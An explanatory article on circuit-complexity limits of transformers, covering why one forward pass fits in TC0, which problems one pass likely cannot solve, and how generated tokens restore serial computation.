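# Circuit-complexity limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass

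## Forward passes, serial steps and circuit classes

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. It writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). To pick each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and one such run is called a forward pass. The number of layers doesn't depend on how hard the question is, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that must happen one after another. Some AI safety researchers find this hopeful, because if a model cannot reason at length inside a pass, its long reasoning has to appear in text that people can read.

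The limit can be stated exactly using circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies what networks of logic gates can compute when the number of gates and the depth of the network are limited. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey its application to transformers in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They argue that it suits transformers better than the older theory of grammars and automata, because an automaton reads a text one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes all the symbols at once in a fixed number of stages.

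### Inside a forward pass

Given a prompt of n tokens, a transformer first turns each token into a vector of d numbers by adding a vector that represents the token to one that represents its position in the text. The number d is called the network's width and is several thousand in large models. Each layer then replaces the n vectors, one per position, with n new ones of the same width.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. Three matrices, fixed after training, compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The score between positions i and j is

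score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √(length of the key),

that is, the query at i multiplied entry by entry with the key at j, summed and scaled down. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores at position i and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Position i then receives the average of the values, weighted in this way. Several of these attention heads run side by side, each with its own matrices, and the layer adds their results to the vector already at the position.

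The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative entry to zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Neither attention nor the feed-forward part contains a loop, and all positions can go through a layer at the same time. This is much of the reason transformers train so fast on modern chips.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on n + 1 tokens. The theory lets n grow without bound, but real models accept text only up to a maximum length, called the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

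### Which way information moves

Models that generate text also use masking, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In practice, the network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and softmax turns those scores into weights of zero.

The vector at position i after layer 61 depends only on the vectors at positions 1 to i after layer 60. Information can therefore move to higher layers and later positions, but not to lower layers. Suppose a model with 80 layers has computed an intermediate result at position 500 by layer 60. Later positions can use it at layer 61 at the earliest, when 20 layers remain, and this is as true of position 50,000 as of position 501. Every path from input to output goes up one layer at each step, so no path has more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is. Production systems store the vectors of earlier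 positions to avoid recomputing them, which reduces the computation in a pass but doesn't change these dependencies.

Information from a transformer's late layers can reach its early layers only through the token the model outputs, which enters the next pass at the first layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this feedback. A longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper, whereas writing T tokens sends the information through T passes in sequence. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers.

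The architecture therefore forces long serial work to pass through emitted tokens. People may not be able to follow those tokens, and He and colleagues state explicitly that their theorems do not require the written chain to be readable or to be a faithful account of anything.

### Parallel work and serial work

One person adding 1,000 numbers needs 999 additions, each of which has to wait for the one before it. A group of 500 people can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, which leaves 500 sums after the first round, then 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The group still does 999 additions in total, but the longest chain of additions that have to wait for one another is ten.

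Following a chain of references through a long table is serial computation in the ordinary sense. Each slot holds the number of another slot, and the task is to start at slot 1 and follow these numbers to the end of the chain, 1,000 links away. Helpers seem useless here, since nobody knows where link 700 starts until somebody has followed link 699.

The example is also a little misleading, because working on all the slots in parallel can shorten the walk. If every slot in the table has its own helper, then in each round every helper can replace the number in its slot with the number found in the slot it points to. After one round every pointer jumps two links, after two rounds four, and after ten rounds 1,024. Overshooting does no harm if the last slot points to itself. This method takes far more lookups in total, because every slot is updated in every round, but it cuts the wait from 1,000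 steps to ten. It works because the whole table exists before the walk begins. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a chain in which a complicated calculation on each value produces the next, such as applying a cryptographic hash function 1,000 times.

The word "serial" has a weaker meaning in the transformer literature than these examples suggest. He and colleagues call a task serial when circuits of *constant* depth can't solve it with full accuracy. Their main test case is to compute the combined effect of n shuffles of five objects, applied in sequence. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, in a tree, takes about log n rounds, just as it does for addition. They still class the task as "maximally serial" because log n grows with n, while the number of layers is fixed. For 1,000 shuffles, log n is about ten, and many models have more than ten layers.

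### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, without loops, that takes bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so depth measures how long the computation takes if any number of gates can run in parallel.

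A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for 1-bit inputs, another for 2-bit inputs, and so on. Complexity theorists study how the size and depth of these circuits grow with the input length n. In all the circuit classes below, size may grow at most polynomially, for example as n² but not as 2ⁿ.

If each circuit in a family can be chosen freely, the family can "solve" problems that no computer can. One example is whether the n-th computer program, in some numbering, ever halts. The answer for each n is a single bit, so the circuit for length n can ignore its input and output that bit, even though no method exists for finding the right bit for every n. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that one short program, given n, print the circuit for length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider only uniform families,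 which are the natural choice for transformers because a single set of weights handles inputs of every length.

These limits concern what happens as inputs grow longer. For inputs of one fixed length, a large enough lookup table can compute any function at depth two. So a statement that a transformer cannot solve a problem means that any given network must fail once inputs are long enough, but these results do not give the length at which it fails.

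### The ladder of classes

Six classes matter for transformers. Each contains the ones above it in the table.

| Class | What it allows | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | the same, with majority gates | deciding whether most bits are 1 |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; gates with two inputs | evaluating a Boolean formula |
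| L | an ordinary computer with memory proportional to log n | finding a path in a network of two-way links |
| NC | depth up to a fixed power of log n; gates with two inputs | computing the determinant of a matrix |
| P | an ordinary computer running for polynomial time | evaluating a circuit |

AC0 circuits can do some tasks that seem to need many sequential steps, such as adding two long binary numbers. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. A circuit can check all these possibilities in parallel with a few layers of large gates, so it does not have to compute the carries one by one.

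Majority gates add the counting that AC0 lacks. With enough constant 0s or 1s added to its inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the original inputs are 1, for any k. A circuit can then compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, in only a few layers. It tests every k in parallel, combines the tests for k and k+1 to check whether exactly k inputs are 1, and takes the OR of the results for odd k. TC0 is the most important class for what follows because a forward pass fits within it, under certain assumptions about numerical precision.

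In NC1, circuit depth grows with input length n, in proportion to log n. An output of a circuit with two-input gates and depth D can depend on at most 2^D input bits, so the circuit needs depth of at least log n for an output to depend on all n bits. Logarithmic depth is also enough to build a majority gate from two-input gates, which is why TC0 lies inside NC1. In *LED*, a paper on language models that revise their text in place, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that any function computed by circuits with large gates and depth (log n)^k can also be computed by circuits with two-input gates and depth (log n)^(k+1). Their example for NC1 is evaluating a nested Boolean expression such as "(1 AND 0) OR (NOT (0 OR 1))". Even if the brackets nest thousands deep on one side, rearranging the expression into a balanced form reduces the depth to log n.

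L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n, where n is the input length. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so a machine with this much memory can store only a handful of positions in the input. That is enough to follow the pointer chain, which requires remembering only the current slot. Finding a path seems to be harder when the links are one-way and can branch. A machine with this much memory can also evaluate an NC1 circuit by traversing it, because it can record its location with one bit per level, for left or right.

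Pointer doubling also shows that every problem in L is in NC, the class of problems that parallel hardware can speed up enormously. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, and each state points to the next. A circuit can write out the whole table of states, then repeatedly double the number of steps each pointer covers until it reaches the end of the run.

P is the usual formal stand-in for the problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. Circuit evaluation, the task of finding a circuit's output from its description and input bits, is the hardest problem in P in the sense that any polynomial-time computation can be translated into it. If polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)^k could solve it, such circuits could solve everything in P. Most theorists think they can't, and that the gates have to be evaluated level by level.

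### Proved and merely believed

Of these inclusions, only the lowest, AC0 in TC0, has been proved strict. The classic example is parity, which TC0 circuits can compute and AC0 circuits can't. With two layers of AND and OR gates, parity needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2^(n−1) strings with an odd number of 1s. Adding layers reduces the size, but no constant number of layers makes it polynomial. Kolaitis and Sengupta, who use majority as their example, credit the separation to a 1984 paper by Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser.

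The standard proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity uses random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits by coin flips. A large AND gate will almost certainly receive a 0, which fixes its output at 0, and a large OR gate will almost certainly receive a 1, which fixes its output at 1. The circuit therefore simplifies layer by layer until its output depends on almost none of the free bits, while parity still depends on all of them. The method fails for majority gates, because coin flips give them about as many 1s as 0s and the free bits can still decide the output. Such proofs against AC0 therefore do not carry over to TC0, which allows majority gates.

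No one has proved that any of these inclusions above TC0 is strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026) list whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If the two were equal, constant-depth threshold circuits could do everything an ordinary computer does in polynomial time, and much of the theory about what transformers cannot do in one pass would be wrong. Hardly anyone expects this, but the claim that a forward pass cannot evaluate long Boolean formulas depends on the belief that TC0 differs from NC1, and the claim that it cannot find paths depends on a similar belief about L. The shuffling task of He and colleagues lies in NC1, so a constant-depth threshold circuit would also solve it perfectly if TC0 equalled NC1.

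AI systems settled many famous complexity questions in the autumn of 2026, so any statement that a problem is open now needs a date. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in one night in October. The one relevant to the ladder of classes proves that L = RL = BPL, meaning that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve no more problems with random bits than without them. OpenAI later released a version for the proof checker Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The result does not settle whether L equals P. Fortnow's catalogue of the theory results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), contains no separation of TC0 from NC1 or of L from P.

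On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.) The proofs show that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent, a polynomial similar to the determinant. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this doesn't separate any classes of Boolean circuits, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones and the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

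An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication appeared a day later. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, it also contains the first lower bound on Boolean circuit size that grows faster than the input for a problem of its kind, checking whether all items in a list differ. The bound is n times a power of log n, but separating TC0 from NC1 would require a bound larger than every polynomial. The problem is also already in AC0, the lowest of these classes, because an AC0 circuit can compare all pairs of items at once.

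The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard problem in NP takes exponential time, was a working assumption across the field until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that news, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. P ≠ NP is a different statement from TC0 ≠ NC1, but his estimate fairly reflects the status of such conjectures, which are very likely true but unproven.

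Specialists disagree about how long this will last. On December 3, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow saw no good approach to P versus NP and did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would place some NP problems outside TC0, but it would not settle the separations that matter for transformers, because TC0, P and every class between them could still be equal.

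## Why one forward pass fits in a constant-depth threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a forward pass lies in TC0. Their proof uses mostly elementary steps to convert a transformer into a family of threshold circuits (circuits with majority gates) that compute the same outputs and whose depth does not depend on input length.

### What stays fixed and what grows

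The number of layers, the number of attention heads, the width and the weights are the same for every input. As the input length n grows, the number of bits in each number also grows, but much more slowly. Under the log precision assumption, the whole vector at a position has at most c log n bits, for some constant c.

In the theory, precision has to grow somewhat with input length, because writing down a position in a text of n tokens takes log n bits. Merrill and Sabharwal chose logarithmic precision because it lets a vector point to a few positions but not store the entire input. If a vector could store the entire input, the question would be trivial. Attention could copy everything to one position, and the feed-forward part, which the proof treats as an almost arbitrary function, could compute the answer there.

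### Lookup tables for short numbers

Most operations in a forward pass combine only two or three vectors at a time. Under log precision, such an operation has k = c log n input bits for some constant c, so it has only 2^k = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can have one AND gate for each possible input, with NOT gates on the bits that are 0 in that input, so that exactly one AND gate outputs 1. For each bit of the result, an OR gate takes the outputs of the AND gates for all inputs where that bit should be 1.

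Three layers of gates can compute any function of so few bits, including products, quotients and exponentials. With 1,024 tokens and 20 input bits, the circuit has about a million AND gates. For a function of n bits, the same method could take 2^n gates, so the proof works only if the numbers are short.

For a real model, these tables would make the circuit too large to build. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so its table has 2^65,536 rows, which is roughly n^3,600 at a length of n = 256,000 tokens. The theorem still holds because the width doesn't change as n grows and n^3,600 is a polynomial.

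### Adding n numbers

Attention also adds up n numbers, one from each position. Together they have about n log n bits, too many for a lookup table, and adding them is the only step in the proof that requires majority gates.

The numbers are in floating-point form, m · 2^e, so the circuit first shifts them to a common scale and treats them as integers. An exponent with (c/2) log n bits can be as large as n^(c/2), so the shifted numbers can be long, but their length is polynomial in n.

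Constant-depth circuits for adding many whole numbers are a classical result. To add 16 numbers, the circuit cuts each into blocks of four bits. The 16 blocks at any one position add up to at most 16 × 15 = 240, which fits in eight bits. The circuit finds this total by wiring each bit worth 8 into a majority gate eight times, each bit worth 4 four times, and so on, and testing all 241 possible totals in parallel. Each total is twice as wide as a block, so totals from neighbouring positions overlap, but totals from every second position fit side by side. The totals from odd-numbered positions therefore form one long number, and those from even-numbered positions form another. An ordinary adder, which works out all the carries in parallel, adds the two. For n numbers, the blocks have log n bits, and the number of stages does not grow with n.

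Finally, the circuit cuts the exact sum back to c log n bits.

### Products, division, exponentials and layer normalisation

A second paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), replaces the big tables in the parts of a layer with arithmetic circuits. The size of these circuits is also polynomial in the width, which eliminates the very large exponents.

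Multiplication reduces to addition, because the product of two binary numbers is the sum of shifted copies of one number, one copy for each 1 in the other. To multiply a vector by a matrix, a circuit computes all the individual products in parallel and then runs one adder for each entry of the result. The feed-forward block needs two of these vector-matrix multiplications. Between them, the circuit sets negative entries to zero by combining each bit of an entry with the negated sign bit in an AND gate.

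Division is much harder, and William Hesse found uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for it only in 2001. One way to divide by y is to scale it to lie between 1/2 and 1 and use the series

1/y = 1 + (1 − y) + (1 − y)² + (1 − y)³ + …

in which each term is at most half the one before. A circuit can compute all the terms it needs in parallel and add them. Each term is itself a product of many numbers. Circuits handle such products through remainders modulo small primes, where a table of logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

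The exponential in softmax can also be computed from a series, as Chiang (2024) shows in detail in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. The circuit writes x as k · log 2 + r, where k is a whole number, r is between 0 and log 2, and log is the natural logarithm, so eˣ = 2^k · eʳ. Multiplying by 2^k only shifts the bits, and the series eʳ = 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + … needs a number of terms proportional to the number of bits of precision wanted. Square roots can be computed in much the same way.

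Real transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at a position so that its entries don't drift to extreme sizes during training. It replaces a vector x with

a · (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖ + b,

where μ is the average of the entries, ‖x − μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and a and b are constants from training. A circuit needs an adder and a division for μ, then products and another adder for the squares, a square root, and one more division.

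### One attention head on four tokens

Suppose an attention head computes its output for the last of four tokens. For simplicity, queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query at position 4 is 1, the keys are 2, 0, 2 and 0, and the values are 6, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 2, 0, 2 and 0. The table follows the original proof, and d⊕ is the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

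| Step | Result | Circuit | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply query and key, then exponentiate | 7.39, 1, 7.39, 1 | four lookup tables in parallel | 3 |
| Add the exponentials | 16.78 | adder with majority gates | d⊕ |
| Divide each exponential by the total and multiply by the value | 2.64, 0.06, 0.88, 0.18 | four lookup tables in parallel | 3 |
| Add the weighted values | 3.76 | adder with majority gates | d⊕ |
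| Combine with the old vector and apply the feed-forward block | new vector at position 4 | one lookup table | 3 |

The attention weights, which appear only inside the third step, are 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06. With 4,000 tokens instead of four, the circuit has 4,000 lookup tables side by side in the first and third steps, and its adders take 4,000 inputs, but its depth is the same. All the positions and heads in a layer can go through these steps in parallel, so a whole layer also has depth 9 + 2d⊕.

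### Stacking the layers

Each layer's circuit takes the output of the one below as its input, and the depths add up. Turning tokens and positions into the first vectors takes another lookup table of depth three. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a threshold circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d⊕) · d.

This formula does not contain the input length n, so the circuit's depth stays constant as n grows. Its size is polynomial in n. TC0 requires both properties. If the adder had depth 10, an 80-layer model would give a circuit of depth 2,323 whether the input had a hundred tokens or a hundred million.

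That constant, a depth of 2,323, is far more than log n for any text a model will ever read, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an 80-layer model solving NC1 problems at ordinary lengths.

### Printing the circuit

The argument so far shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each input length n. To place transformers in *uniform* TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal also had to show that a program with memory proportional to log n can print the circuit for length n.

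The program goes through the layers, heads and positions in nested loops, which need only a few counters. It doesn't have enough memory to store what it has already printed, but to connect a new gate it needs the numbers of the earlier gates that feed it. The proof therefore pads all circuits of the same kind with unused gates until they are the same size, so that the program can calculate any gate's number with simple arithmetic. The program must also compute the rows of the lookup tables, so the proof assumes that the functions inside a layer need little memory to compute. Ordinary feed-forward blocks on short numbers meet this condition.

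Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened this to log-time uniformity, which requires a program to answer any question about a single gate, such as its type or whether it feeds another gate, in time proportional to log n, about as long as it takes to read the gate's number. They made the number of gates in each component a power of two, so the program can find a gate's component by dropping the last bits of the gate's number. Constant-depth threshold circuits that meet this stricter condition provably cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, so at least this limit on transformers doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

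### The same bound as a sentence of logic

In 1990 David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing proved that log-time-uniform TC0 contains exactly the problems that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express. In this logic, the quantifiers "for all" (∀), "there exists" (∃) and the majority quantifier "for at least half" (M) range over positions in the text. They correspond to large AND, OR and majority gates in the circuit, respectively. Formulas can also test which token stands at a position, compare two positions, and read single bits of a position's number.

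Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃ k, ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

The sentence is true exactly when at least half of the tokens are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a. The first two conditions together require an even split. The sentence is true of aaaabbbb and false of aaabbbbb and baaaabbb.

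They prove that for any log-precision transformer that gives yes-or-no answers, one fixed sentence of this kind gives the same answer on every input of every length. The sentence for a large model would be enormous. It also follows that the answer of the whole forward pass always equals one bit of the quotient of two integers. First-order logic without majority quantifiers can define both integers from the input, so a single integer division is the only step that can require more than AC0.

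The translation goes only from transformers to logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic have no equivalent transformer. They also conjecture that sentences with quantifiers nested at most two deep are enough to express any transformer.

### How the bound depends on attention and precision

Researchers have proved similar bounds for several idealised transformers, which differ mainly in how attention turns scores into weights and how many bits are used to store each number.

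Theorists often replace softmax with a simpler rule. *Unique hard attention* puts all the weight on one position with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. *Average-hard attention* divides the weight equally among all positions with the highest score. In the four-token example, positions 1 and 3 tie for the highest score, which is 2. Softmax gives 3.76, average-hard attention gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and unique hard attention with the leftmost rule gives 6.

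Unique hard attention does no summing, so its circuits need no majority gates. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved in 2022 that transformers with this kind of attention stay within AC0 even with unlimited precision. For average-hard attention, *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) extended an earlier non-uniform TC0 bound to uniform circuits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied softmax attention with a constant number of bits.

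| Attention | Bits per number | One forward pass lies in | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | unlimited | AC0, non-uniform | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Softmax | constant | AC0, non-uniform | Li and colleagues |
| Average-hard | proportional to log n | TC0, log-space uniform | Strobl |
| Softmax | proportional to log n | TC0, log-time uniform | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Average-hard, no layer normalisation | exact fractions | TC0, log-time uniform | Chiang |
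| Softmax | polynomial in n | TC0, log-time uniform | Chiang |

**Constant precision.** With a constant number of bits, a transformer loses the ability to count. Suppose every number has three significant bits, so that 8 and 10 exist but 9 doesn't. A running total that grows by 1 reaches 8 and stays there, because 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. Li and colleagues proved that a sum rounded this way is in AC0. If one running total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded. A total with this property can't cycle, which it would need to do to tell odd counts from even ones. The result then follows from a classical theorem about automata.

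Log precision is the better model of real transformers at realistic text lengths, even though they use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is and so strictly belong in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how many tokens a head can attend to equally before the weights round to zero. The limit is about 10^42 tokens in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, but only about 2,000 in an 8-bit format. Experiments also support placing them in the larger class, TC0. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to take the majority of up to 32 bits, and the best of them still scored above 90% at 256 bits, on a scale where chance is zero.

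Merrill and Sabharwal's adder computes the exact sum and rounds once at the end, whereas real chips round along the way, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three significant bits: (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8, because 9 rounds to 8 twice. Li and colleagues objected that the TC0 proof depends on exact addition, where order doesn't matter. A chain of n additions with rounding after each is a serial computation with n steps, and it isn't obvious that a shallow circuit can reproduce it. Li and colleagues proved that a shallow circuit can if the numbers have log precision and no exponent, and in 2024 they left the floating-point case open.

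This gap between the theorem and the hardware probably matters little. To get around the bound this way, a model would have to use its rounding errors for useful computation, and chips usually add numbers in parallel groups rather than in one long chain.

Chiang (2025) showed that a transformer stays in TC0 even when its numbers have polynomially many bits. The hard part was addition, because an exponent with that many bits can be exponentially large, and shifting all the numbers to a common scale would then take exponentially many bits. Chiang's circuit instead groups numbers of similar size and adds up each group exactly. The groups are so far apart in size that only the largest total matters, unless it falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the second-largest total decides which way to round.

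Chiang's proof for average-hard attention needs no rounding. If the weights are rational, so is every number in the network. Putting n fractions over a common denominator makes them up to n times as long, so after L layers the numbers have at most about n^L times as many bits as at the start. Since L is fixed, this growth is polynomial, and TC0 circuits can do the arithmetic. The bound also covers softmax with exact real numbers, provided the network's final output always differs from the threshold between yes and no by some margin. This margin can be as small as 2^(-p(n)) for a polynomial p, which is far smaller than hardware could detect.

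TC0 remains an upper bound in all these cases. Kolaitis and Sengupta state that this bound is essentially tight if the width can grow polynomially with n. For a fixed width, Altabaa and colleagues report that theorists conjecture transformers cannot solve some TC0 problems. Transformers given enough filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that precision determines whether these padded models can compute AC0 or TC0, while the type of attention, the width and any precision beyond log n make no difference.

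### Why transformers can still be Turing-complete

In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. Their theorem is consistent with the limits above because it is about a different machine. As Ahvonen and colleagues note, the construction uses numbers of arbitrary precision and a model that generates tokens and reads them back in. It also sets no limit on how many tokens the model may generate.

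Turing-completeness depends on the generated tokens, and high precision is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Pérez and his co-authors used average-hard attention, and Chiang's theorem shows that a single pass with such attention stays within TC0 even with exact fractions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that softmax transformers with only log precision are Turing-complete if they can generate any number of tokens.

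Merrill and Sabharwal concluded from their bound that transformers are not Turing-complete in practice. This is true of a single forward pass but too broad for language models, which nearly always condition on their earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their formal setup does not cover models that do this.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that "any model architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will obey limitations similar to it." They call this the parallelism tradeoff. Training at today's scale is practical only if thousands of processors can work at once, so if the speculation is right, any architecture that can be trained at that scale will also be computationally shallow.

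Merrill and Sabharwal base the conjecture on the one case they proved and on their interpretation of it. They think transformers ended up in TC0, the class of problems that enough processors can solve in a constant number of steps, because their designers wanted them to be parallel. They did not define "parallelizable" formally, and whether the conjecture holds depends on the definition. If it means taking a fixed number of steps for inputs of any length, with each step simple enough for threshold gates, the conjecture is true almost by definition. If it means running fast on parallel hardware, the conjecture looks too strong. For example, modern chips can add a list of numbers quickly by summing them in pairs, although the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. Svete and colleagues showed that transformers that use filler tokens and repeat their layers about log n times can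 solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class for threshold circuits with depth proportional to log n. TC1 contains all of NC1 and L, so unless these classes equal TC0, such a network is more powerful than an ordinary transformer and still highly parallel.

A model can also be parallel in training but serial in use. A transformer, for example, processes a whole text in one pass during training but generates new text one token at a time.

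## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute, and how far it reaches

A forward pass under log precision fits in TC0, so no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC0 on inputs of every length. But apart from some extremely hard problems such as the permanent, nobody has proved that any familiar problem lies outside TC0. Most impossibility results for transformers are therefore conditional, meaning that one pass cannot solve the problem unless two complexity classes that look different are equal. The few unconditional results apply to simplified transformers or to tasks that theorists designed for the purpose.

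### Limits that depend on unproved conjectures

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a very simple computation can translate every other problem in the class into it. If one forward pass could solve a problem that is complete for NC1, TC0 would contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

| Problem | Complete for | One pass cannot solve it unless |
|---|---|---|
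| Composing shuffles of five objects | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Evaluating a Boolean formula | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Finding a path through two-way links | L | TC0 = L |
| Finding a path through one-way links | NL | TC0 = NL |
| Solving linear equations in non-negative unknowns | P | TC0 = P |
| Evaluating a circuit | P | TC0 = P |

NL is L with guessing added. When the machine has more than one possible next step, it may guess which to take, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of guesses ends in acceptance.

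The first row is surprising because five objects have only 120 arrangements, and tracking them takes almost no memory. Yet David Mix Barrington proved in 1986 that a list of shuffles of five objects can imitate any Boolean formula. Suppose shuffle A moves the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and shuffle B moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Doing A, then B, then A backwards, then B backwards leaves every object in a new place. If we perform A and its reversal only when x is true, and B and its reversal only when y is true, the objects move exactly when "x AND y" is true. When x is false, only B and its reversal can remain, and they cancel. The same happens with A when y is false.

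Appending the reverse of the expected result gives NOT, because the objects then stay put when the statement is true and move when it is false. OR follows from AND and NOT. Formulas can be nested because x and y can themselves be the outcomes of such lists. Each level of nesting makes the list about four times as long, so a formula of depth log n becomes a list of roughly n² shuffles. This method fails with four objects, because repeated rounds of "A, B, A backwards, B backwards" end in a shuffle that moves nothing.

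Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that, unless TC0 = NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can keep track of five objects through shuffle sequences of every length. This holds even if the sequences use only the 60 even shuffles, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. This set, called A5, has become a standard test of serial computation in neural networks.

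The theorem rules out only perfect accuracy, but for shuffles, a network that was right on 90% of random lists would be almost as surprising, because it could be used to handle every list. Inserting a random shuffle followed by its reversal between every two neighbours in a list, then merging each inserted shuffle with the neighbour next to it, leaves the combined effect unchanged. Adding one more random shuffle at the end, and reversing it in the answer, makes the whole list look random. The network could then be run on many lists disguised this way, and the most common answer taken. A constant-depth circuit can do all of this if it may use random bits.

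Merrill and Sabharwal list solving Ax = b among the problems complete for P, but this holds only if the entries of x may not be negative. Without that condition, parallel algorithms solve the system in about (log n)² rounds, so the problem is in NC. It is still probably too hard for one pass, because it is at least as hard as deciding whether a path exists between two nodes in a network of two-way links. We can write that path problem as linear equations by giving each link an unknown current, positive or negative, and requiring the currents to balance at every node, except that one unit enters at the start and leaves at the destination. These equations have a solution exactly when a path exists.

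Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes AI planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a start to a goal under given rules. In its general form, this problem is complete for the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. A classical theorem shows that this class is larger than L, so this limit does not depend on a conjecture. However, in the hardest cases even the shortest plan has exponentially many steps, and the theorem does not limit how well a single pass can handle ordinary planning problems.

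### Limits that need no conjecture

Hahn (2019) proved the first unconditional limit in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, for transformers with unique hard attention, where each head puts all its weight on one position. The proof fixes a few input symbols whose scores are so high that the heads attend to almost nothing else. Repeating this layer by layer leaves, say, 90% of the input bits free, while the output depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with the input length. If the input is long enough, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity of the input, so the transformer computes the wrong parity for one of the two inputs. A similar argument shows that hard attention cannot check whether brackets match. The proof holds for any numerical precision and any feed-forward computation.

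For softmax attention, Hahn obtained a much weaker result. Changing one of n input symbols changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, so on long inputs a transformer that computes parity can assign only slightly more probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

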